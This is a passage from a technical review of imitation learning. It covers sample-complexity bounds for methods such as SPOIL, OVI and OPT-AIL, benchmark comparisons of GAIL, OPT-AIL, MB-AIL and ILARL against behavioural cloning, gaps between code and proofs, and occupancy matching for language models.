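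Suppose $\mathcal Q$ consists of linear functions $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$ with $d$ known features. The critic's update is then a single formula. It computes

$$\hat g_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\phi(s_i,a_i)-\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s_i)\,\phi(s_i,a)\Big]$$

and sets $\theta_k$ to the longest allowed vector in this direction. The actor needs to store only the sum of all the $\theta_k$. The estimation error $\Delta_k$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}/(1-\gamma)$, up to logarithms.

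For a rescaled target $\bar\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, the theorem requires about $d/((1-\gamma)^2\bar\varepsilon^2)$ pairs. In terms of the ordinary value gap, that is

$$n=\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

For nonlinear classes, the sum of the critic's functions is no longer a single vector. The proof has to cover every policy that $K$ different functions could produce, so the squared estimation error grows with $K$. Since $K$ itself grows as $1/((1-\gamma)^2\bar\varepsilon^2)$, the count becomes

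$$n=\frac{\ln A\,\ln N_Q}{(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4},$$

where $N_Q$ measures the size of the class, as in OPT-AIL's guarantee. The power of $1-\gamma$ is 4 on the rescaled return. Finding the best critic may also be computationally hard in this case.

Without its entropy bonus and reward penalty, IQ-Learn has the same objective as SPOIL, $\mathcal L$. IQ-Learn solves for the policy first and then optimises $Q$, a problem that can be highly nonsmooth without regularisation. SPOIL solves for $Q$ first, so the critic's maximum bounds the value gap of the current policy. AdVIL, an earlier method, uses the same objective but updates each player with one gradient step. SPOIL's proof doesn't cover such updates, because its second line requires the critic to find the maximum.

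### What the structural assumption buys

SPOIL works for any expert, including one that uses memory or whose policy is too complex for any policy class the learner could use. All linear MDPs satisfy its linear assumption, and so do some MDPs with nonlinear rewards and transitions. The learner needs to know the features of actions the expert didn't take, whereas FRA-IL needs only the expert's reward features.

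The dependence on the effective horizon is less impressive, since the power $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ is the same as in the textbook bound for cloning. With $d=40$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, SPOIL's formula gives 40 million expert pairs, before constants, while FRA-IL's gives at most 4,000, even if the reward weights can have length $\sqrt d$. The linearity of action values doesn't make up for the information FRA-IL gets by running its policy.

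SPOIL needs far more data than cloning if the expert is deterministic and every state-action pair has its own feature. In the town with 1,000 crossings and four directions, its formula gives 4 billion pairs for the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, compared with about a million for cloning.

Moulin and colleagues leave open whether an analysis of cloning could exploit the structure of the MDP when the expert is outside the policy class. It can for the natural class of policies with probabilities proportional to $e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot w}$, where $\phi$ is SPOIL's feature map. The gradient of the cloner's average log-likelihood with respect to $w$ is $\hat g$, the vector in the critic's update. This gradient is zero at the maximum, so $\hat{\mathcal L}(\pi;Q)=0$ for every linear $Q$, and only the estimation error remains in the bound. Limiting the length of $w$ handles cases without a finite maximum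 but introduces logarithmic factors. This cloner therefore has the same guarantee as SPOIL, even if it can't reproduce the expert's policy.

This doesn't contradict the earlier example in which cloning failed because every policy in the class turned left equally often at two kinds of crossing. Features that can't distinguish the crossings can't represent the action values either, since a left turn is harmless at one and disastrous at the other. The benefit comes from a few features that represent all action values, and SPOIL is one of several ways to use them.

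### Knowing only the expert's action values

Requiring $\mathcal Q$ to contain the values of every policy is a strong condition, but *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves that containing only the expert's values is not enough offline. Suppose a trip has two decisions and starts at one of $X$ crossings. At each crossing, one road leads to a hotel and the other to a campsite, and the expert always goes to the hotel. Each place has two doors, only one of which earns a reward of 1. The expert would choose the correct door at the campsite if it arrived there, so both roads have value 1. A class of two functions is then enough to represent the expert's action values, one for each possible location of the campsite's correct door.

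No recording shows which campsite door is right. The learner can avoid the campsite only by copying the expert's choice of road at each crossing, which takes on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ trajectories. Some offline methods can fail even with unlimited data, because they choose actions only by their values and both roads have the same value. SPOIL's condition rules this out unless the class is very large. The two roads have different values under a policy that picks the wrong campsite door, so the class would have to represent every possible arrangement of roads.

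Asking the expert one question at the campsite would solve the problem. OVI, an algorithm from the same paper, queries the expert in this way. It compares actions in the learner's own states using the expert's action values, whereas SPOIL compares them in the expert's states using the learner's action values. OVI's function class $\mathcal Q$ therefore has to contain only the expert's action values. If the total reward per episode is at most $R$, OVI needs about $H^5R^4\ln A\,\ln|\mathcal Q|/\varepsilon^4$ expert answers, with no term for the logarithm of the number of policies.

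*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives another lower bound for offline learners, for the case where a student language model can't represent its teacher's policy. Even if the teacher is perfect and the student's policy class contains an optimal policy $\pi^\star$, the number of demonstrations must grow with the largest ratio $\pi^\star(y\mid x)/\pi_E(y\mid x)$ over prompts $x$ and answers $y$. If the student can learn only a short solution that the teacher gives 1% of the time, this ratio can be 100. If the class contains the teacher's policy, the ratio is 1 and no longer increases the number of demonstrations needed.

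### Recordings of other behaviour

An offline learner may also have recordings of people who aren't experts. They show where other actions lead, which is the information that expert data lack. The method that Ahn and colleagues analyse starts from the problem of minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_E)$ over the polytope of occupancy measures. Let $D(s,a)$ be the distribution of the pooled recordings, and $v(s)$ the price for violating the flow equation at $s$. Solving for $\mu$ leaves

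$$\min_v\;\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\,v(s)+\ln\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,e^{A_v(s,a)}\Big],$$

$$A_v(s,a)=\ln\frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{D(s,a)}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s).$$

A discriminator trained to distinguish expert state-action pairs from pairs in the pooled data estimates the logarithm of the ratio. The learner then applies behavioral cloning to all the recorded data, weighting each pair in proportion to $e^{A_v(s,a)}$.

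Extra data can help only if they cover the relevant states and actions, since weighting cannot supply missing data. If the estimated ratio were exact, any state-action pair the expert never visits would get zero weight, even a turn that leads back to the expert's route. The learner can copy that turn only because a neural-network discriminator smooths its estimates.

Such data can also be used to learn a model of the transitions. The algorithm MILO, from *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021), does this and penalises actions that the data covers poorly, the opposite of an exploration bonus. In tests, performance fell as the extra data covered less of the expert's behaviour, and it was generally worse without the penalty. With data from a random policy, MILO still reached more than 20% of the expert's performance in three environments.

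Two papers from November 2026 extend offline matching to other kinds of data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* drops the usual assumption that the recorded states are distributed roughly like the expert's. *DexDICE* learns from one expert in safety and another in performance, and gets information about transitions from unlabelled recordings.

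*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a learner that can't reproduce the expert but can interact with the environment and restart from recorded states. In its analysis, the most useful extra data cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can represent, and these may not be the data closest to the expert. For instance, a learner driving a truck too long for the expert's shortcut would learn more from recordings of an ordinary driver on the main road.

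## Do experiments behave as the theory predicts?

According to the theory, occupancy matching should beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are few, and by a wider margin when the effective horizon is long. Algorithms with better interaction bounds should need less interaction, and offline matching should do about as well as cloning. Most published tests use simulated robots. Researchers train an expert on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, record some of its runs as demonstrations, and score the imitator on the same reward, which is withheld from it during training.

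### Learning from a few demonstrations

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioral cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning on nine control tasks. Each recorded trajectory had only about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average returns on five of the tasks. "Feature matching" is Abbeel and Ng's objective with a neural-network policy.

| Task (expert's return) | Trajectories | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
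|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3,571) | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah (4,463) | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Ant (4,228) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (9,575) | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (−4.1) | 4 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 |
| | 18 | −4.8 | – | −8.3 |

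With four trajectories on Hopper, a one-legged robot, cloning got about 1% of the expert's return, while GAIL matched the expert. With 25 trajectories, cloning nearly matched the expert too. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper, but on the four-legged Ant it did worse than a random policy, which scores −70. This fits the theory, because matching feature expectations guarantees a return close to the expert's only if the reward is close to a weighted sum of the features.

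Cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target. With four trajectories, GAIL scored below even the random policy's −43. With 11, the two methods were about equal. One likely reason for cloning's advantage is that the arm can correct a bad movement at the next step, so mistakes have no lasting consequences. Another is that the target's position is part of the state and changes from run to run. With only four recorded targets, a discriminator can tell the learner's runs from the expert's by their targets, which no policy can change.

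These scores are less precise than they look because, for the walking and running robots, each comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy and so doesn't show how much the result varies when training is repeated. On a two-legged walker, cloning's score fell from 5,947 with 11 trajectories to 1,599 with 25, probably because of luck in training. Ho and Ermon also fitted the cloned policy to only 70% of the data and used the rest to decide when to stop, which left about 140 state-action pairs for training when there were four trajectories.

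Later experiments gave broadly similar results. Xu and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight tasks from the DMControl benchmark with 1 to 10 expert trajectories, 500,000 environment steps and five random seeds. OPT-AIL matched or beat four other imitation methods on every task and clearly outperformed behavioral cloning. With one trajectory, it was the only method to reach or approach the expert's level on three tasks: spinning an object with a finger, running on two legs and hopping on one.

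The test of MB-AIL in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* used 64 trajectories per task, so demonstrations were less scarce. The scores are averages over three seeds:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
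| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL and OPT-AIL performed similarly on the two simpler robots, but only MB-AIL came near the expert on Humanoid, where GAIL reached 27% of the expert's return. In a 2016 experiment, GAIL surpassed its humanoid expert with 80 short trajectories, or about 4,000 state-action pairs, after 75 million steps of interaction, so a lack of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the 27% result. How well each method trains its networks seems to matter more.

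The guarantees don't explain success with one trajectory. OPT-AIL's bound on the value gap after $n$ demonstrations is of order $H\sqrt{\ln N_R/n}$, where $N_R$ measures the size of the reward class. For $n=1$ and any sizeable class, the bound exceeds the largest possible return. The best available explanation is Xu and colleagues' analysis of tasks with inescapable bad states, which bounds the gap by roughly one step's reward. On Hopper, their matching learner scored 33 points below its expert, or about nine steps' reward if that expert earned as much per step as Ho and Ermon's. But the theorem assumes finitely many states, known dynamics and an exact solution of the matching problem, and none of these holds for a neural network controlling a robot.

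### Longer horizons

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the discount factor directly in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Each method learned from three expert trajectories of 1,000 steps, and the adversarial methods could also take 3 million steps in the environment. The table shows discounted return as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Method | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
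|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | 38 | 27 | 13 |
| | GAIL | 18 | 49 | 81 |
| Hopper | Cloning | 99 | 56 | 18 |
| | GAIL | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Walker2d | Cloning | 105 | 71 | 32 |
| | GAIL | 99 | 98 | 92 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, cloning slightly outperformed GAIL on Hopper and Walker2d and scored more than twice as high on HalfCheetah. At $\gamma=0.999$, it was far behind GAIL on all three tasks. Cloning doesn't use $\gamma$ in training, so raising $\gamma$ only gives later steps more weight in the score. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight, and a robot that is about to fall can still score well in that time. The decline in cloning's score therefore shows that its mistakes have lasting effects.

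The experiment doesn't show whether the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon. Quadratic growth would increase the cloner's value gap a hundredfold between $\gamma=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.999$. On Hopper the gap grew fifteenfold, from 121 to 1,815. It had little room to grow further, because the expert's return at $\gamma=0.999$ was only 2,223. Episodes also end after 1,000 steps, so the sum of the discount weights rises only from 100 to 632. A clear test would need a cloner that errs much less than once per effective horizon.

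Xu and colleagues also ran DAgger, which collects new expert labels during training. With these settings it collected about 20,000, on top of the 3,000 recorded pairs. At $\gamma=0.999$ it reached 91% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, 86% on Hopper and 94% on Walker2d. GAIL did better on Hopper and about as well on Walker2d without any new expert labels.

Foster and colleagues, whose theory removes cloning's horizon penalty, report results that seem to conflict with those of the discount-factor experiment. They varied the episode length on standard reinforcement-learning tasks and in text generation, and found that cloning's loss as a share of the total reward did not grow noticeably as episodes got longer. But longer episodes also meant longer demonstrations, so the cloner had more data. In the discount-factor experiment, the dataset stayed the same size while later steps gained weight.

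The discount-factor experiment doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem either. For a deterministic expert, the theorem bounds the share of reward that cloning loses by $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, up to a constant. With a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and three trajectories, this expression equals 5.6. The share can't exceed 1 when rewards are nonnegative, so the bound doesn't rule out cloning failing completely with so little data.

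### Fewer interactions

ILARL has a better interaction bound than Proximal Point Imitation Learning (PPIL), and Viano and colleagues tested whether it also needs less interaction in practice. Their agent can move in four directions and has to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding a costly area in the middle. At each step, with 10% probability, the environment pushes the agent towards that area regardless of its action. The expert chooses a trained policy's action half the time and a random action otherwise.

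With one expert trajectory, every method that interacted with the environment beat cloning, but with two, only ILARL and REIRL did. REIRL is an older inverse reinforcement-learning method with no comparable guarantee. ILARL matched the expert in both cases and needed the fewest environment trajectories, ahead of PPIL, GAIL, IQ-Learn and AIRL, a variant of GAIL that also tries to recover the reward. When the expert was deterministic, ILARL and REIRL were again the fastest and matched cloning with one demonstration.

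This agrees with the order of the bounds for ILARL and PPIL, but it is weak evidence that the bounds explain the result:

- The reward is linear in the ten features the learner uses, but the transitions are not, so ILARL's theorem doesn't apply.
- The theorem calls for an exploration bonus with a coefficient of order $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 for ten features and $\gamma=0.99$. The experiment used 8.
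- ILARL updated its policy after every five trajectories, while GAIL and AIRL used batches of 6,144 states. Viano and colleagues chose the larger batches because they improved those methods' final scores, but they also make each update more expensive.
- For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, the bound gives $10^{15}$ episodes, which would take thousands of years at a million steps per second.

Viano and colleagues also compared ILARL with BRIG, their algorithm for fixed-length episodes. BRIG needed less interaction, as its bound suggests, but the test problem had only one decision per episode, so the result provides no evidence about learning the dynamics.

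OPT-AIL's learning curves are a harder test of the theory. With one demonstration, OPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the other methods on all eight DMControl tasks, and much faster on the hopping and running tasks. It beat PPIL, whose guarantee requires persistent excitation. Most of the other methods have no comparable interaction bound, so their ranking can't confirm or refute the theory.

In practice, much of the reduction in environment interaction came from reusing data. In 2016, GAIL took 25 million steps to train on Hopper. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) combined adversarial imitation with a policy learner that reuses old transitions, and reduced interaction by a factor of ten on average. It didn't use the kind of exploration bonus that the proofs rely on.

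### Offline matching against cloning

Moulin and colleagues report that a neural-network version of SPOIL, the offline method with a guarantee under action-value realizability, outperformed cloning on standard benchmarks and was competitive with the best existing methods. These results go beyond what their theorem implies, because with linear features, cloning with a suitable policy class has the same guarantee as SPOIL. A consistent advantage would have to come from how neural networks generalise or how easily they train.

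ValueDICE lost its apparent advantage over behavioural cloning once the cloned network was trained with weight decay, so comparing SPOIL with cloning is most informative when the cloned network is regularised equally carefully.

### Where the code departs from the proofs

Discriminators usually count every recorded step equally instead of discounting later ones. Ahn and colleagues found the same mismatch in offline methods. Zhu and colleagues call the unweighted version a "bag of states" because it keeps the states but drops their order. GAIL's 2016 experiments used $\gamma=0.995$ for the policy updates. At that discount, the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode have 63% of the discounted weight but only 20% of the unweighted samples.

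Matching the unweighted samples can still be justified if all episodes last $T$ steps. The undiscounted return is then $T$ times the average reward over those samples, so with rewards in $[0,1]$ the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most $T$ times the total variation distance between their visit frequencies. Benchmarks usually report undiscounted returns, so the discriminator's objective fits the final score better than the discounted theory does. But the policy update still maximises a discounted sum, so the policy and the discriminator no longer have the same objective.

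Episodes that end early cause a different problem. In the theory, an agent that finishes a task moves to a terminal state and stays there, and the occupancy measure includes this time. Many implementations stop recording and count all later rewards as zero. GAIL's reward $-\ln D$ is never negative, so the learner can collect more reward by prolonging the episode.

Suppose the expert finishes a task in ten steps and $\gamma=0.99$. The discriminator cannot distinguish a perfect imitator from the expert, so $D=0.5$ and the imitator earns 0.69 per step, for a discounted total of 6.6. A learner that stays forever in states the discriminator classifies easily, with $D=0.905$, earns only 0.1 per step but a discounted total of 10. The full occupancy measure would clearly separate the two, because the expert spends 90% of its discounted time in the terminal state, which this learner never reaches.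 Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* by adding terminal states to the data and learning a reward for them.

Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid end an episode when the robot falls, so a reward that is never negative encourages the robot to stay upright. This incentive may explain part of GAIL's success on these tasks. GAIL also succeeded on HalfCheetah, which doesn't end episodes when the robot falls, so the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

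The discount-factor experiments offer a further clue because they included a Wasserstein version of GAIL that subtracts the average from its rewards. This makes many rewards negative and removes the bonus for staying upright. At $\gamma=0.999$, this version earned 80% as much as GAIL on HalfCheetah but only 54% on Hopper and Walker2d. Other differences between the two methods could also have caused these results.

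Replay buffers, which store data from earlier policies, look like another departure, but Xu and colleagues showed that reusing this data for the reward fits the theory. In round $i$, the reward player's loss is the learner's reward on its latest trajectory minus the expert's average reward. A standard online-learning method, follow the regularised leader, chooses the reward that minimises the sum of all past losses plus a penalty. Over $k$ rounds, that sum is

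$$k\,\Big(\text{average reward in the whole buffer}-\text{average reward in the demonstrations}\Big).$$

Training against the whole buffer is therefore the same as applying this method, whose average regret over $K$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ for a convex reward class. Chen and colleagues' theorem on data reuse covered only recent policies, although they had seen that using all earlier data also works in practice.

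The policy part of OPT-AIL's code differs more from its proof. The theorem uses a greedy policy and the exact minimum of an optimistic objective, but the implementation trains a separate policy network, replaces part of the objective with a slowly updated copy of the value network, and takes one gradient step at a time. The theorem's bound includes optimisation errors, but there is no general way to tell how large they are for a neural network. The theorem also covers a policy drawn at random from all rounds, while practitioners normally use the latest one.

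Xu and colleagues' bound for GAIL suggests that discriminators with fewer layers should generalise better, but they found no clear effect of depth in their experiments. A moderate penalty on steep gradients in the discriminator worked better than no penalty or a very large one. This fits their theory, in which a discriminator can be too flexible or too restricted.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 50 such design choices by training over 500,000 agents. It found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tuned on artificial demonstrations may do badly with human data. The robot and gridworld experts in the experiments above were all trained policies, so those experiments show little about how well the algorithms imitate people, even though the theory allows experts who are inconsistent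 or rely on memory.

### Occupancy matching in language models

In text generation, each action just adds a token to the text so far, so the transition law is known and deterministic. A language model therefore needs only computation to produce its own trajectories, and training can start from any point in an expert's text. The learner doesn't have to explore to learn where its actions lead, so persistent excitation and exploration bonuses matter much less.

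The occupancy measure also has a simple form. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y_1,\dots,y_t$, the weight of adding token $a$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,\nu_0(x)\,\pi(y_1\mid x)\cdots\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\pi(a\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

Matching this measure exactly is the same as matching the distribution of the expert's texts. Next-token training, which is behaviour cloning, has the same goal, and both methods reach it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The methods differ when the match is imperfect. Next-token training penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's text, but it doesn't evaluate text the model generates.

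A robot that stumbles can return to a state in the recordings, and matching rewards it for doing so. A language model can't recover this way because it only adds tokens, so a text with a wrong token never returns to a recorded state. If the model makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per token, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers contain at least one mistake.

Cundy and Ermon (2023) addressed this in *SequenceMatch* by adding a backspace action that deletes the last token. The transitions remain known and deterministic, but the model can undo a mistake and return to text like the expert's. The method matches occupancy measures without a discriminator, using a divergence that also penalises generated text that doesn't resemble the data. It outperformed next-token training on text generation and arithmetic.

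*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) adapted IQ-Learn, whose objective is the next-token log-likelihood plus a penalty that depends on the value of the next state. A squared penalty is biased in most environments because the recorded next state is only one of several possibilities, but this bias doesn't arise in text, where each choice of token leads to only one next state. In their experiments, the method kept the model's answers more diverse than next-token training did while maintaining or improving task performance, even without newly generated text.

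*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) also applies adversarial training to language models. It trains a student model against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the student's answers from a teacher's. This is close to GAIL, but the discriminator scores whole answers rather than single tokens. The method consistently outperformed ordinary training on the teacher's answers. One student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation on chat prompts.

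The transitions are no longer known when a model uses tools or talks to people. After a web search or a question to a user, the next state includes a reply that the model can't compute in advance. The learner then has to interact with its environment to learn what its actions lead to, so exploration matters again.
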